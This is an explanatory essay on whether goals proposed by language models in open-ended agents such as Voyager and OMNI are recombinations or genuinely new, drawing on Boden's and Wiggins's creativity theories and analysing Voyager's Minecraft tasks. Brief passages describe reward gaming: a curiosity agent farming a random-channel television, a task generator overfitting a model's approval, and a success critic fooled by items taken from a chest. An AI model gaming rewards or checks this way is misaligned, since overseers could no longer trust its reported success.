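# Goals proposed by language models in open-ended agents: recombined or new?

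## What are these agents, and how does a language model set their goals?

An open-ended agent is a computer program that acts in some environment, usually a game or a simulated room, without a final task. Its designers want it to keep finding new things to do and to learn. In many recent agents, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses what to try next. The agent prompts the model for a goal, attempts it, and then prompts it for another. Voyager, OMNI-EPIC and LMA3 are well-known examples. Some newer agents get even less direction. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each, encouraging them to be curious but giving them no task. The agents stacked towers, arranged cubes in patterns and, in one case, went bowling with a rock.

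Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, written P(Xₜ | X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁). The output is this whole distribution, as *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) explains. A separate step then picks one token from it, either the most likely or a random draw. That token is added to the text, and the calculation runs again. Developers train the model by adjusting it until it gives high probability to the words that actually follow in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. A goal proposed by a language model is therefore a sample from a distribution shaped by human writing.

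Besides human writing, "post-training", the refinement of a model for particular tasks after the first stage of training, also influences a language model. Developers increasingly get their gains from it, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that no term in the training objective refers to the world. The model rates how plausible a sentence is as text, so when setting goals it may well suggest boiling an egg in a kitchen that has no eggs. Something else has to check whether the goal is possible.

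### Rewards, goals and tests

The checking usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A reward function takes an action and the situations before and after it, and returns a number, such as 1 if the egg is now in the pan and 0 if not. The learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to raise the total reward over time, usually giving less weight to later rewards. In the textbook case, an engineer sets the agent's goal by writing a single reward function.

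An agent with many goals needs a way to measure progress towards each one. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact representation of the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. "Make the kitchen feel welcoming" describes a goal, but an agent cannot learn from attempting it until somebody supplies R. The survey uses "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate, pursue and evaluate their own goals. In the standard multi-goal setup, by contrast, engineers fix the goals and the rewards in advance.

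An autotelic agent need not be open-ended, since it could cycle through the same five goals forever. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines open-endedness relative to an observer who watches everything a system produces and tries to predict what comes later. Here ℓ(t, T) is the observer's expected error in predicting the item at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is novel if, for any t and T, some later item is harder to predict from the same history, so that ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T) for some T′ later than T. It is learnable if a longer history always reduces the error, so that ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t′ is later than t. A system that is both novel and learnable is open-ended for that observer.

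Whether a series is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order. The later articles keep surprising the reader and the earlier ones help with them, so the series is open-ended until the reader's memory fills up. Yet every article records something that people already know. An agent could therefore pass this test without ever setting a goal that was new to humanity.

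An agent's program and standing instructions also limit its goals. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes agents that pick their own immediate goals, but notes that these limits always apply, even when the instructions are as vague as a request for long-term creative impact.

### Why designers stopped writing the goals themselves

A long list can give an agent many goals, but it eventually runs out, and a good one is hard to write. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) observe in *OMNI* that whoever writes the list has to cope with the number of possible tasks and match them to the agent's skill, which changes as it learns.

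Before language models, the main alternative to a list of goals was to reward the agent for reaching states that were new to it or that it predicted badly. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), an agent whose only reward was its own prediction error discovered eleven levels of Super Mario Bros. The same paper contains the standard counterexample, in which the researchers put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Because the next channel was unpredictable, the agent could keep getting reward by switching channels. The television drastically slowed its learning, although with enough training the agent sometimes learned to reach the exit reliably.

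The problem persists despite several attempts to fix it. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports an example on a 30-by-30 grid, half of it predictable and half pure noise. After 35,000 steps, an agent that wandered at random, with no curiosity bonus, had an average error of about 2.3 when predicting the predictable half. An agent with a plain prediction-error bonus had an error of about 7.1, roughly three times as high.

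One remedy is to reward progress instead of surprise. Random channels on the television never become more predictable, so a designer can steer the agent away from them by favouring tasks where its success rate is changing. But the agent may still pursue trivial tasks. Zhang and colleagues imagine one that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly different configurations, each of which is learnable and, strictly speaking, new. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, make the same complaint about agents that enumerate the ways to arrange furniture in a house. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. An agent can probably satisfy any formula for novelty that an engineer writes down by making trivial changes.

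### The argument from culture

One influential account holds that the formulas leave out other people. In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) point out that the autotelic agents of the time built their goals from their own physical experience. The goals were therefore very concrete (make the camera image match this target image) and mostly resembled effects the agents had already produced. Human goals are far more varied and abstract, and people do not work them out alone. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that children first encounter many mental skills in social exchanges and later internalise them. Drawing on his work, Colas and colleagues argue that artificial agents need the same social immersion, because an agent that develops in isolation cannot learn what people value or find worth attempting.

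A follow-up paper, *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023), mentions everyday goals such as clapping to encourage someone, finishing college and learning the piano. It is hard to see how a novelty bonus would lead an agent to adopt finishing college as a goal.

Immersing an agent in human society is slow and expensive, so a language model serves as a cheaper substitute. The 2022 paper calls such models "(imperfect) cultural models" because they have learned norms, customs and interests from an enormous amount of writing, along with its falsehoods and prejudices. The paper also acknowledges that culture narrows an agent's search. This helps when the agent needs to know that knives are usually in kitchens, but it hurts when the culture is wrong, as when support for an Earth-centred cosmos delayed acceptance of the Sun-centred one. The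 paper proposes that agents test what they inherit against their own experience and revise it.

In OMNI, Zhang and colleagues used a language model as a "model of interestingness" to judge which tasks are worthwhile and new. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained to predict their writing should have learned the difference. The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were far too hard. An agent that drew tasks at random learned 3 of the interesting ones, and an agent that chose tasks based on its own learning progress learned 9. Adding the language model, which lowered the priority of boring tasks, raised this to 14.

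This is a clear gain on an easy test. The boring tasks were mostly of the form "collect seven wood" where "collect wood" was already on the list, and the experimenters had decided beforehand which 15 tasks counted as interesting. Further runs with compound tasks and synonyms also went well. The experiment showed that a language model can reproduce a human judgement that nearly everyone would make, but it did not test whether the model could recognise something worthwhile that no person had thought of. Zhang and colleagues also expected that if a task generator were trained hard enough to win the model's approval, that approval would eventually stop tracking what is interesting.

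### Once round the loop

Most of these systems share a basic cycle, illustrated here with an invented example set in a simulated kitchen that has a stove, a tap, a pot, some eggs and a drawer of spoons.

1. The program writes a prompt, which is the text that the language model will continue. It describes the current state ("the pot is on the counter, the stove is off"), lists the actions available, and asks for a goal that is new, interesting and within reach. It also includes entries from the task archive, the stored record of goals already tried. So far the agent has opened the fridge and filled the pot, and has failed to crack an egg into a bowl.
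2. The model continues the text with a goal: "Boil an egg." It adds a test, which is that the egg is in the pot and its state is "cooked".
3. The agent tries. It puts the egg in the water, puts the pot on the stove and never turns the stove on.
4. The test comes back false, and the program files the goal under failures. Some rounds later the model suggests it again, the agent switches on the stove, and the test comes back true.
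5. The archive now contains a boiled egg, so the next prompt is different, and so is the distribution from which the next goal comes. Perhaps the model suggests peeling the egg.

In one OMNI example, the prompt stated that the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, but could not yet find bread or open the fridge. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, proposed slicing the potato, picking up the knife and locating the coffee machine, and wrote each goal as a short piece of code that checked properties such as "isSliced". The agent learned 13 tasks with GPT-4's goals, compared with 2 with random goals. Du and colleagues found that about 65% of the goals a language model proposed in Crafter were sensible and achievable. Most of the rest either didn't fit the situation or went against common sense, and about 5% of all the goals were things the game does not allow, such as building a house.

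Designers differ most over how to test whether an agent has met its goal. Code is precise, but it can only check properties that the simulator keeps track of, which don't include qualities like "welcoming". Du and colleagues used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images so that similar meanings lie close together. They compared the embedding of the goal with the embedding of a caption of what the agent had just done by measuring the cosine of the angle between them, which is near 1 when the two mean nearly the same. The agent earned a reward when the cosine was above a set threshold. The loosest test uses another language model as the judge. In *SIMA 2*, a Google DeepMind project, the SIMA Team (2025) used the company's Gemini model both to set tasks in video games and to score a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. The agent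 then trained on its own scored attempts. A language model can judge almost any goal that can be put into words, but then the same kind of model both sets the goals and decides whether they were met.

The archive soon grows too large for a model to process at once, so *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) compares each new task only with the most similar old ones.

If the kitchen runs for a thousand rounds, the model might propose drumming a rhythm on the pot with two spoons. No engineer listed this goal, the agent has never done anything like it, and the archive holds nothing similar. But pots, spoons and rhythms all appear in the model's training text, and very likely so do children drumming on pots. Whether such a goal is new depends on what "new" means. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished combining familiar ideas from changing the rules that make ideas possible. Do these agents' goals only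 recombine concepts that people had already written down, or has any goal come from outside those concepts?

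## What would count as a goal outside the concepts a model inherited?

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes three kinds of surprise, each associated with a different way of producing ideas. The idea may be unlikely, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. It may fit a familiar way of thinking, although nobody had noticed that it did. Or it may have seemed impossible until somebody had it.

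### Combining, exploring and transforming

A combinatorial novelty joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Boden's example is a cartoon of Ken Livingstone, the first elected mayor of London, as a newt, which works because he was famously fond of newts. She argues that a random pairing of ideas is worth little unless some intelligible link connects them. Drumming on the kitchen pot with two spoons has such a link, because pots ring when hit. Balancing a spoon on every egg is also a combination, but there is no obvious reason to do it.

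*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) divides recombination into association (a chain of links from one thing to another), analogy (matching the structure of two things) and blending (merging two things into one that has properties of its own). When asked to blend Adam Smith with bacteria, one of Anthropic's Claude models invented a "market colony", which coordinates through local signals and evolves its own exchange protocols. The 35 models in the study scored 10 to 16 percentage points lower on blending than on the other two tasks, but nearly all of them outscored the 75 human participants on every task. An agent whose goals were only recombinations could therefore still propose things that nobody had thought of.

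Exploratory novelty arises within a conceptual space, which Boden describes as a structured style of thought that people usually pick up from their culture, such as limericks, chess or a theory in chemistry. The style makes many thoughts possible, and people have had only some of them. Noughts and crosses is so small that players have made every possible move countless times, while chess still has room for new ones. Boden compares exploration to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. If the kitchen simulator passes heat between objects that touch, an agent could set out to cook an egg by leaning it against a hot pot. The simulator allowed this from the start, even if its designers never thought of it.

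Transformational novelty requires altering or dropping a rule of a style of thinking, so that thoughts become possible that were, in Boden's words, "literally inconceivable" before. Few goals clearly qualify, but proving that a statement is unprovable is one. For some two thousand years, mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate (through a point not on a line there is exactly one parallel to it) from his other axioms, and some may well have suspected that it couldn't be done. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians found geometries in which the other axioms hold and the postulate fails. Later work on formal systems defined a proof as a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a permitted step. Without that definition, nobody could have taken an arbitrary statement and aimed to show that no such list ends with it.

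In terms of the pair g = (z, R), a rough version of the description z had existed for centuries. The test R was missing, because "no proof exists" has no exact meaning until somebody defines what a proof is. Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, build this dependence into their definitions. They count questions and goals among the products of a science, alongside laws and techniques, and attach to each product the assumptions that make it intelligible, so nobody can have a goal without the assumptions attached to it.

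### New to whom?

Boden treats the question of who had the idea first as a separate one. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The comparison is new to the girl, although Shakespeare made it four centuries earlier. Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Every historically creative idea is also psychologically creative, but the reverse is often false.

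With language-model agents, "new to the system" is ambiguous. Boiling an egg is new to the agent if its archive contains no boiled eggs, even though the language model was trained on thousands of recipes. In *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) treat a text as new to the model if it was absent from the training data. They note that such a text may also be new in history, since developers commonly train on all the data they can get. This rule is sensible for texts but works poorly for goals, because a sentence that has never appeared anywhere may still express an aim that people have often written down in other words. Franceschelli and Musolesi also describe novelty "in the eye of the beholder", where an output is new only to the person watching. For example, the pot drumming may seem new to someone only because they haven't spent much time with toddlers.

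### Rules, search and standard

Boden's map is a metaphor. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, tried to make it exact enough to apply to programs. The starting point is a universe U that contains every possible concept, finished or unfinished. A set of rules R gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, and the concepts that score at least 0.5 make up the conceptual space C:

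C = {c ∈ U : R(c) ≥ 0.5}

(This R is a set of rules, not the reward function in g = (z, R).) Boden had not distinguished the rules that decide what belongs to the space from the methods for searching it. Wiggins gives the search methods their own symbol, T, a function that takes the list of concepts reached so far and returns the next list. The standard, E, scores how good a concept is. An expert organist and a struggling student who both harmonise a tune in the style of Bach share the same rules but search differently. The standard has to be separate from the rules because a limerick can be recognisable as a limerick and still be bad.

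All three parts have counterparts in a goal generator:

| Part | In a goal generator | In the simulated kitchen | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | The form of answer the program accepts, what the simulator contains, and what the success test can check | Goals about pots, eggs and spoons, with tests on properties such as "cooked" | Giving the tests a new property to check |
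| Search | Sampling from the language model, given the prompt and the archive | Asking for something new, interesting and within reach, and taking a random draw | Rewriting the instructions, or retraining the model that proposes goals |
| Standard | The filter that accepts or rejects proposals | A second model's verdict on whether the goal is interesting | Revising what counts as interesting |

The test for any such agent is then whether it can change its rules for what counts as a goal, its way of searching, or its standard for judging a goal's worth. Changes that the designers make don't count. In *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes*, Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024) also consider only the elements that the agent itself can alter when they apply Wiggins's scheme to learning agents.

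As its archive grows, the agent runs the same search procedure on a longer list of past results. In Wiggins's scheme, that list is the input to the search, so this is ordinary exploration rather than a change of search. The longer list does shift the model's likely answers, which can look like a change in how the agent thinks.

If the simulator doesn't model sound or timing, no test can tell whether the agent kept a rhythm, so the drumming goal breaks the kitchen's rules even though it is common in human writing. Wiggins uses the term aberration for cases where the search produces something that the rules exclude. The impossible goals that Du and colleagues' language model proposed in Crafter are also aberrations. Aberration is perfect if all the excluded concepts are valuable by the standard, productive if some are, and pointless if none are. Wiggins suggests widening the rules to admit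 the valuable concepts and adjusting the search to stop producing the worthless ones. A program that just deletes the drumming goal and asks for another makes neither change.

Conversely, the rules may permit a concept that the search never reaches, as when the model never proposes leaning an egg against a hot pot. An agent could fix this by changing only its search. Wiggins counts that as a transformation too, though a smaller one, because it changes how one agent works but not the space of possibilities.

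### Changing the rules is a search one level up

In Wiggins's account, a system changes its own rules by searching for new ones. Each possible set of rules is written as a string of symbols, and the system searches among those strings in the same way that it searches for concepts. This higher-level search has its own rules (which strings make sense as rule sets), its own way of moving from one string to the next, and its own standard. At a minimum, Wiggins requires that the new rules, with a search to go with them, add at least one concept that is valuable by the old standard. The usual example is August Kekulé's discovery that benzene is a ring. Kekulé extended chemists' rules for carbon molecules, which had allowed chains, to allow rings too, and chemists judged his proposal as they already judged others, by whether it explained the data.

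On this account transformation is exploration at a higher level, and a language model can do it if somebody sets up the levels. In *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), the researchers begin with a problem P, requirements H that have to stay fixed, and working assumptions R that may change. Ordinary prompting draws a solution s directly. Their method has the model draw new assumptions R′ and then a solution under them:

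p(s | P, H, R) becomes p(R′ | P, H, R) · p(s | P, H, R′)

The rules do change here, but the model draws the new rules as it drew the old solutions, from outputs to which it assigns high probability, and the procedure for doing so stays fixed. A third level that revised this procedure would have a fixed procedure of its own. Asking whether a system can transform its space therefore makes little sense without specifying which level.

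The method also needs a filter, because most changes to a set of rules are useless. *Universe of Thoughts* keeps a change only if it preserves the original task and its core difficulty while allowing a different kind of solution. An open-ended agent has no original task to preserve, so its designers would need another standard for choosing which changes to keep.

Boden thinks this is the difficult part. Programs that evolve images alter their own rules at random, and she calls making such transformations "relatively easy". Stating what makes one image better than another is much harder, so a person, perhaps a gallery visitor, supplies the standard by picking the winners in each generation. Wiggins leaves open how a discovery might change the standard itself. Of the three questions in the diagnosis, the theory helps least with this one.

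Wiggins also requires that a creator searching among possible rules be "in some sense aware" of the rules it now follows, a condition many programs would fail. If it breaks them by accident, Wiggins would call that serendipity. A modest version of this condition for a program is that it can read and rewrite its rules. In the kitchen example, the list of properties that a success test may check would have to be a file the agent can edit.

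### Is transformation well defined?

Ritchie's *A closer look at creativity as search* (2012) identifies a gap in this account. Wiggins's upper level sorts possible systems into acceptable, valued and reachable ones, but it doesn't define when one system is a transformation of another. Ritchie proposed that a new system transforms an old one if the upper search can get from the old to the new and some concept is more acceptable under one than the other. Ritchie noted that the difference may concern just one concept. Adding a spatula to the kitchen would then count as a transformation, as non-Euclidean geometry does. Ritchie had earlier argued that "conceptual space" and "transformation" were too vague to test the claim that the highest creativity consists in transforming a space, although this need not stop people from writing creative programs.

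Wiggins had already conceded much of this. If changing the rules adds only one concept to the space, the change may matter no more than finding something very obscure that the old rules allowed. Wiggins concluded that Boden's boundary between exploring and transforming is ill-defined if we look only at the results, and tried to preserve the distinction by looking at the process.

One way out is to treat transformation as a matter of degree. Schapiro, Black and Varshney draw a science as a network in which each rule points to the assumptions it depends on, with the axioms at the bottom. The transformative potential of a rule v is then the number of other rules that depend on it:

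T(v) = |depends(v)|

The paper proves that the rule with the highest score is always an axiom. This follows almost directly from the definition, since whatever depends on a rule also depends on everything beneath it. Counting what depends on a rule is still useful. Removing the parallel postulate affects every result that relies on it, including the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. In the kitchen, a spatula allows a few goals involving spatulas. Letting the success tests read a clock would allow boiling an egg for exactly four minutes, filling the pot before the stove gets hot, drumming in rhythm and many other goals. The method's weakness is that somebody has to draw the network first, and the paper acknowledges that the method may suit formal subjects such as mathematics best.

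Lahikainen and colleagues uncovered a more awkward problem when they translated Wiggins's scheme into Markov decision processes. These are the standard mathematical description of an agent in reinforcement learning, consisting of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The researchers listed eleven possible translations and worked out three of them. If a "concept" is a state, the conceptual space is the set of all states. The agent can't change that set, so it can never transform its space. If a concept is a whole trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, then the space contains every trajectory τ whose probability exceeds some threshold α, where

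P(τ) = ∏ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Under the trajectory translation, any learning that pushes a trajectory across the threshold counts as a transformation. When the kitchen agent learns to turn on the stove and boil an egg, it has therefore transformed its conceptual space. Under the state translation, the same agent has explored its space, because the boiled egg was always one of the simulator's possible states. The trajectory translation also blurs Wiggins's distinction between rules and search, because the policy determines both.

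Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need* (2026), dispute even the benzene ring example. They drop the idea of rules that forbid concepts. In their view, the ring was never invalid for Kekulé, only so unusual that he was unlikely to think of it. They instead give each idea a probability that the creator will reach it, given the ideas already found, and define transformation as a change in those probabilities. This approach suits language models, which have probabilities and no explicit list of forbidden ideas.

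### Three things "inherited" could mean

*Creativity of Deep Learning* (Basalla, Schneider and vom Brocke, 2020) attributes the limited novelty of deep learning partly to its being tied to a conceptual space that comes from the training data. Which ideas fall outside that space depends on how broadly it is defined. For a language model, it could include everything its vocabulary can express, everything people could define using concepts in the training text, or everything the model would come up with in a realistic number of attempts. People who disagree about whether a goal came from "outside" may just have different spaces in mind.

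If a model's conceptual space is everything its vocabulary can express, no goal written in text can fall outside it. Ritchie offers the set of all finite sequences of words and punctuation as a possible universe for writing, and a language model's tokens can spell out any of them. The model also gives each sequence some probability, because it computes a score for every token, then exponentiates the scores and divides by the total to get probabilities. An exponential is never zero, so (rounding aside) no token is ruled out, and neither is any finite string. The space therefore contains every goal that anyone will ever write down, along with a vast amount of gibberish. In Wiggins's terms, the conceptual space covers the whole universe, so transformation has no meaning.

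A goal that is possible in this sense can still be extremely unlikely. Suppose that stating a goal takes 20 tokens and that the model gives each of them a probability of one in a thousand. The whole string then has a probability of (10⁻³)²⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰. Drawing a billion goals every second since the Big Bang would give about 4 × 10²⁶ draws, and the chance that any of them produced this string would still be less than one in 10³³. Counting a billion equally likely wordings of the same goal would raise the probability per draw only to 10⁻⁵¹.

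Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens before sampling, as Franceschelli and Musolesi note in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026), which argues that language models can combine and explore but not transform. This gives some strings a probability of exactly zero. But an engineer can remove the cutoff by changing one setting, and it would be strange if that alone let a model go beyond human concepts.

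Definability seems more promising as a test, but it is too strict. It counts a goal as new only if nobody could define it using the concepts in the training text, and people often define new concepts in old words. The definition of a proof given above uses "list", "statement", "follows" and "step", and an unprovable statement is one that no such list ends with. Euclid could have understood every word. The test would therefore treat unprovability as a concept the ancient Greeks already had, and the best example of a transformational goal would not count as new.

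The goals this version does exclude are mostly uninteresting. For example, some of the target images that early autotelic agents tried to match must have shown arrangements that nobody had ever described, or could describe exactly in a sentence. Those goals came from outside human text but were still trivial.

A goal stated in plain English can still use a new concept, because people can define endless concepts with existing words, including ones nobody has defined yet. Nearly all of these definitions would be pointless, so choosing one that turns out to matter is an achievement. Inventing a word doesn't show that a concept is new. For example, an agent could call an egg in a drawer a "drawegg", but that definition wouldn't be useful to anyone.

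That leaves what the model would reach in practice. Ritchie's definitions include the set of concepts reachable in m steps, for a system that can search only so far, and the probability threshold of Lahikainen and colleagues has a similar effect. If a goal has probability p on each draw and the agent makes N independent draws, its chance of appearing at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which is close to Np when that product is small. A one-in-a-million goal has about a 0.1% chance of turning up in a thousand rounds. This version excludes a great deal, and it fits the way these agents work.

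By this standard, no goal that an agent has proposed could come from outside, because proposing it shows that it was within the agent's reach. The natural comparison is with the same language model, given the same number of draws but not the agent's history. If the archive's contents raise the probability of each of the goal's 20 tokens from one in a thousand to one in two, the goal's probability rises from 10⁻⁶⁰ to about one in a million. The agent's experience would then have brought within reach a goal that the model would almost certainly not have produced alone. That would be a finding about the agent, but it would not show that the goal was new in history, since a person might already have had the same idea.

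### Four checks

None of the three spaces settles the matter on its own. A candidate goal can instead face four checks, which draw on what was useful in each:

1. It has no close precedent. Nobody has recorded the same aim with much the same test, in whatever words.
2. It rests on a new definition that does real work. One can always replace a defined term with its definition, so the term need not be indispensable. But the definition has to pick out something worth trying or measuring that people had not picked out before.
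3. It has a usable success test, which a person or a program can apply and which an attempt could either pass or fail.
4. It leads to further goals that nobody could have stated in a usable form without it.

Proving a statement unprovable passes all four when judged against what existed before formal systems. It had no close precedent, it rested on an exact definition of proof, and other mathematicians could check a claimed success. Afterwards they could ask whether a formal system can prove its own consistency, or whether a mechanical procedure can decide which statements have proofs. Pot drumming fails because it has close precedents. Laying out forty spoons in a particular order very likely has no precedent and is easy to test, but it needs no new definition and opens up no further goals. A random string of 20 tokens also has no precedent, but it usually provides no way to test for success.

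Some of the checks are harder to apply than others. A search through human writing can turn up a precedent but cannot prove that none exists. It may take years to see whether a goal leads to others, so a goal that an agent proposed last month could fail that check only because too little time has passed.

The checks also apply to the goal, whereas the diagnosis of rules, search and standard applies to the system that produced it, so their results can differ. A goal might pass every check even though the agent's rules are fixed, and an agent that often rewrites its rules might still propose only familiar goals. Wiggins observes that an outsider often can't tell from a result whether the creator changed the rules, changed the search or just searched well.

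## Were any of Voyager's Minecraft tasks new?

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) includes the prompts given to the model, so outsiders can examine what was behind the results. Voyager plays Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks that players dig up, carry and turn into other things. The game has no set ending, but its tools progress from wood through stone and iron to diamond, a sequence called the "tech tree". The paper credits the agent with "novel discoveries" made without human help.

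### How Voyager sets and attempts a task

Voyager uses separate prompts to have GPT-4 propose tasks, write the code that carries them out, and judge whether they succeeded. It never retrains the model.

The prompt for proposing tasks opens with an aim in the player's voice: "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible". It then lists the agent's surroundings and possessions, and the tasks the agent has completed or failed. The researchers add some of this information gradually, so that the agent begins with basic skills. The prompt includes nearby creatures after five completed tasks, and health, hunger and the time of day after fifteen. After fifteen tasks it also includes questions and answers about the game, both written by a cheaper model, GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 can use a Minecraft wiki for the answers, but the researchers made this optional because the model already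 had good knowledge of the game.

GPT-4 reasons about all this in writing and then names one task. The prompt's sample answer for an agent with an empty inventory is "Obtain a wood log".

Next, GPT-4 writes a short JavaScript program for the task. The program can call functions the researchers supplied for actions such as mining and crafting, and it can reuse programs from the skill library. The library stores every program that has worked so far, indexed by the embedding of its description. For each new task, the system retrieves the five closest matches. In a check of 309 retrievals, the right skill was among the five 96.5% of the time.

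First attempts often fail. If the program tries to make a stone shovel without enough wood, the game's chat shows that it needs two more sticks. GPT-4 uses this feedback, along with any error messages from the code, to rewrite the program. After each attempt, GPT-4 also acts as a critic, deciding whether the task is done and suggesting a fix if it isn't. After four unsuccessful rounds, the system records the task as failed and requests another.

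### A grid of verbs and items

The researchers asked for tasks in the form of a short phrase and gave six patterns: mine a block, craft an item, smelt an item, kill a creature, cook a food, equip an item. The first five also take a quantity. They then ruled out all placing, building, planting and trading tasks, with "Placing 4 torches" as an example of what not to propose. The version of GPT-4 available to them could read only text, and somebody would have to look at the screen to confirm that the torches were in place. (They banned shelters for another reason too, which was to keep the agent exploring.)

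A typical Voyager goal is therefore a choice of verb v, quantity n and item i, and the set of goals G is roughly part of a grid:

G ⊂ {mine, craft, smelt, kill, cook, equip} × {1, 2, 3, …} × {items and creatures in the game}

Changing the quantity adds no new concept, and the game's designers fixed the set of things a task can involve. If that set had a thousand members, the six verbs would give at most 6,000 kinds of task, including many that make no sense, such as smelting a zombie.

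Not all of Voyager's tasks fit the grid. The list of patterns ends in "etc.", and even the sample task about the wood log uses a verb that isn't on it. The skills that Wang and colleagues print include filling a bucket with water, mining ten blocks of deepslate below height zero, and catching five fish "safely". The deepslate program does look for blocks below that height, but the fishing program contains nothing about safety. It has the agent walk to the water, cast five times, and cast again if a cast is interrupted.

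The critic usually judges success from the agent's final inventory. For a task to mine three logs, two oak logs and two spruce logs pass. For a task to kill a zombie, rotten flesh counts as proof because zombies drop it, so an agent that took the flesh from a chest would presumably pass too. The critic also sometimes failed to accept string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider. Its prompt includes a worked example that uses the names of nearby blocks to confirm that a wheat seed was planted, so the ban on planting was broader than the success check required.

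### What the agent found

Voyager collected an average of 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. Its three runs yielded 63, 58 and 67 items. AutoGPT, the strongest competitor, collected between 11 and 25, and ReAct never collected more than four. Voyager was also the only agent to make a diamond tool, which it did in one run after 102 rounds.

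Three runs is very few. When Yu and Lu (2024) reran Voyager in *ADAM* with a later version of GPT-4, it obtained a diamond in two of three runs. Voyager also had some help choosing goals in the comparison. The other agents were told only to explore and get as many items as possible, whereas Voyager's prompt recommended rare resources and tools made of better materials. The sample questions for GPT-3.5 also included how to obtain diamond ore.

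When the researchers replaced GPT-4's proposals with random tasks, Voyager obtained 93% fewer items. They drew the random tasks from 101 items that Voyager had already obtained using GPT-4's curriculum. A random draw may select a diamond sword before the agent owns a wooden pickaxe. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 puts tasks in a sensible order, but it can't show whether GPT-4 invents any. A hand-written list of ten tasks ending with a diamond also did worse than GPT-4, though nobody would expect so short a list to lead to 63 items.

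Minecraft's designers had created every item in these counts, and players had described the game's contents in public guides long before 2023. The discoveries were new to the agent's archive, but not to people, and hardly to GPT-4.

Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, make this last point precise by splitting discovery into steps. Take the task of obtaining rotten flesh. Leaving aside any other way of getting it, the chance of success S is

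S = C × R × E

where C is the chance of coming across a zombie, R the chance of then recognising that zombies drop rotten flesh, and E the chance of then killing one. For somebody who has never played, R may be small. For Voyager it is close to 1, because GPT-4 had learned the fact in training. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues also built a game of their own in which single letters replaced all the meaningful names, so that no prior knowledge applied. There the larger models in a family were often worse at recognising that they could build a useful machine. Voyager's record is therefore weak evidence about how such agents would do in a world that nobody has written about.

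Yu and Lu came closer to testing this in Minecraft itself by changing the crafting recipes, so that what people had written about the game was no longer true. Their agent, ADAM, reached diamonds, while none of the baselines, including Voyager, got past raw iron. ADAM learns what an action requires by removing one item at a time and checking whether the action still produces the result. In the ordinary game, Voyager was much quicker at first, making a wooden tool in about 8 steps, compared with 23 for ADAM. Voyager's inherited knowledge evidently helped it only while the recipes were unchanged.

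That experiment is mainly about how to reach a goal, and ADAM was no more inventive than Voyager in choosing one. But assumptions about recipes also affect the choice of goal, because Voyager prompts GPT-4 for a next task that isn't too hard, and GPT-4 can only judge difficulty from those assumptions.

### The copper sword

The best candidates for a new goal appear in the paper's limitations section. GPT-4 occasionally told the agent to craft a "copper sword" or a "copper chestplate", neither of which existed in Minecraft. Wang and colleagues classed these proposals as hallucinations.

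The copper tasks probably came from extending a pattern by one step, from iron to copper. In all three runs, the agent had copper ingots and had already made an iron sword and an iron chestplate from iron ingots. The prompt also told it to upgrade its equipment using better materials. Each task combined a material and a type of item that were already in the game.

Mojang, the studio that makes Minecraft, added a copper sword and a copper chestplate to the official game about two years after GPT-4 proposed them. Viberg (2025) announced the update for Mojang in *Play The Copper Age today* on 30 September 2025. The changelog for the new version lists both items, which players craft from copper ingots. The sword does as much damage as a stone one and lasts longer.

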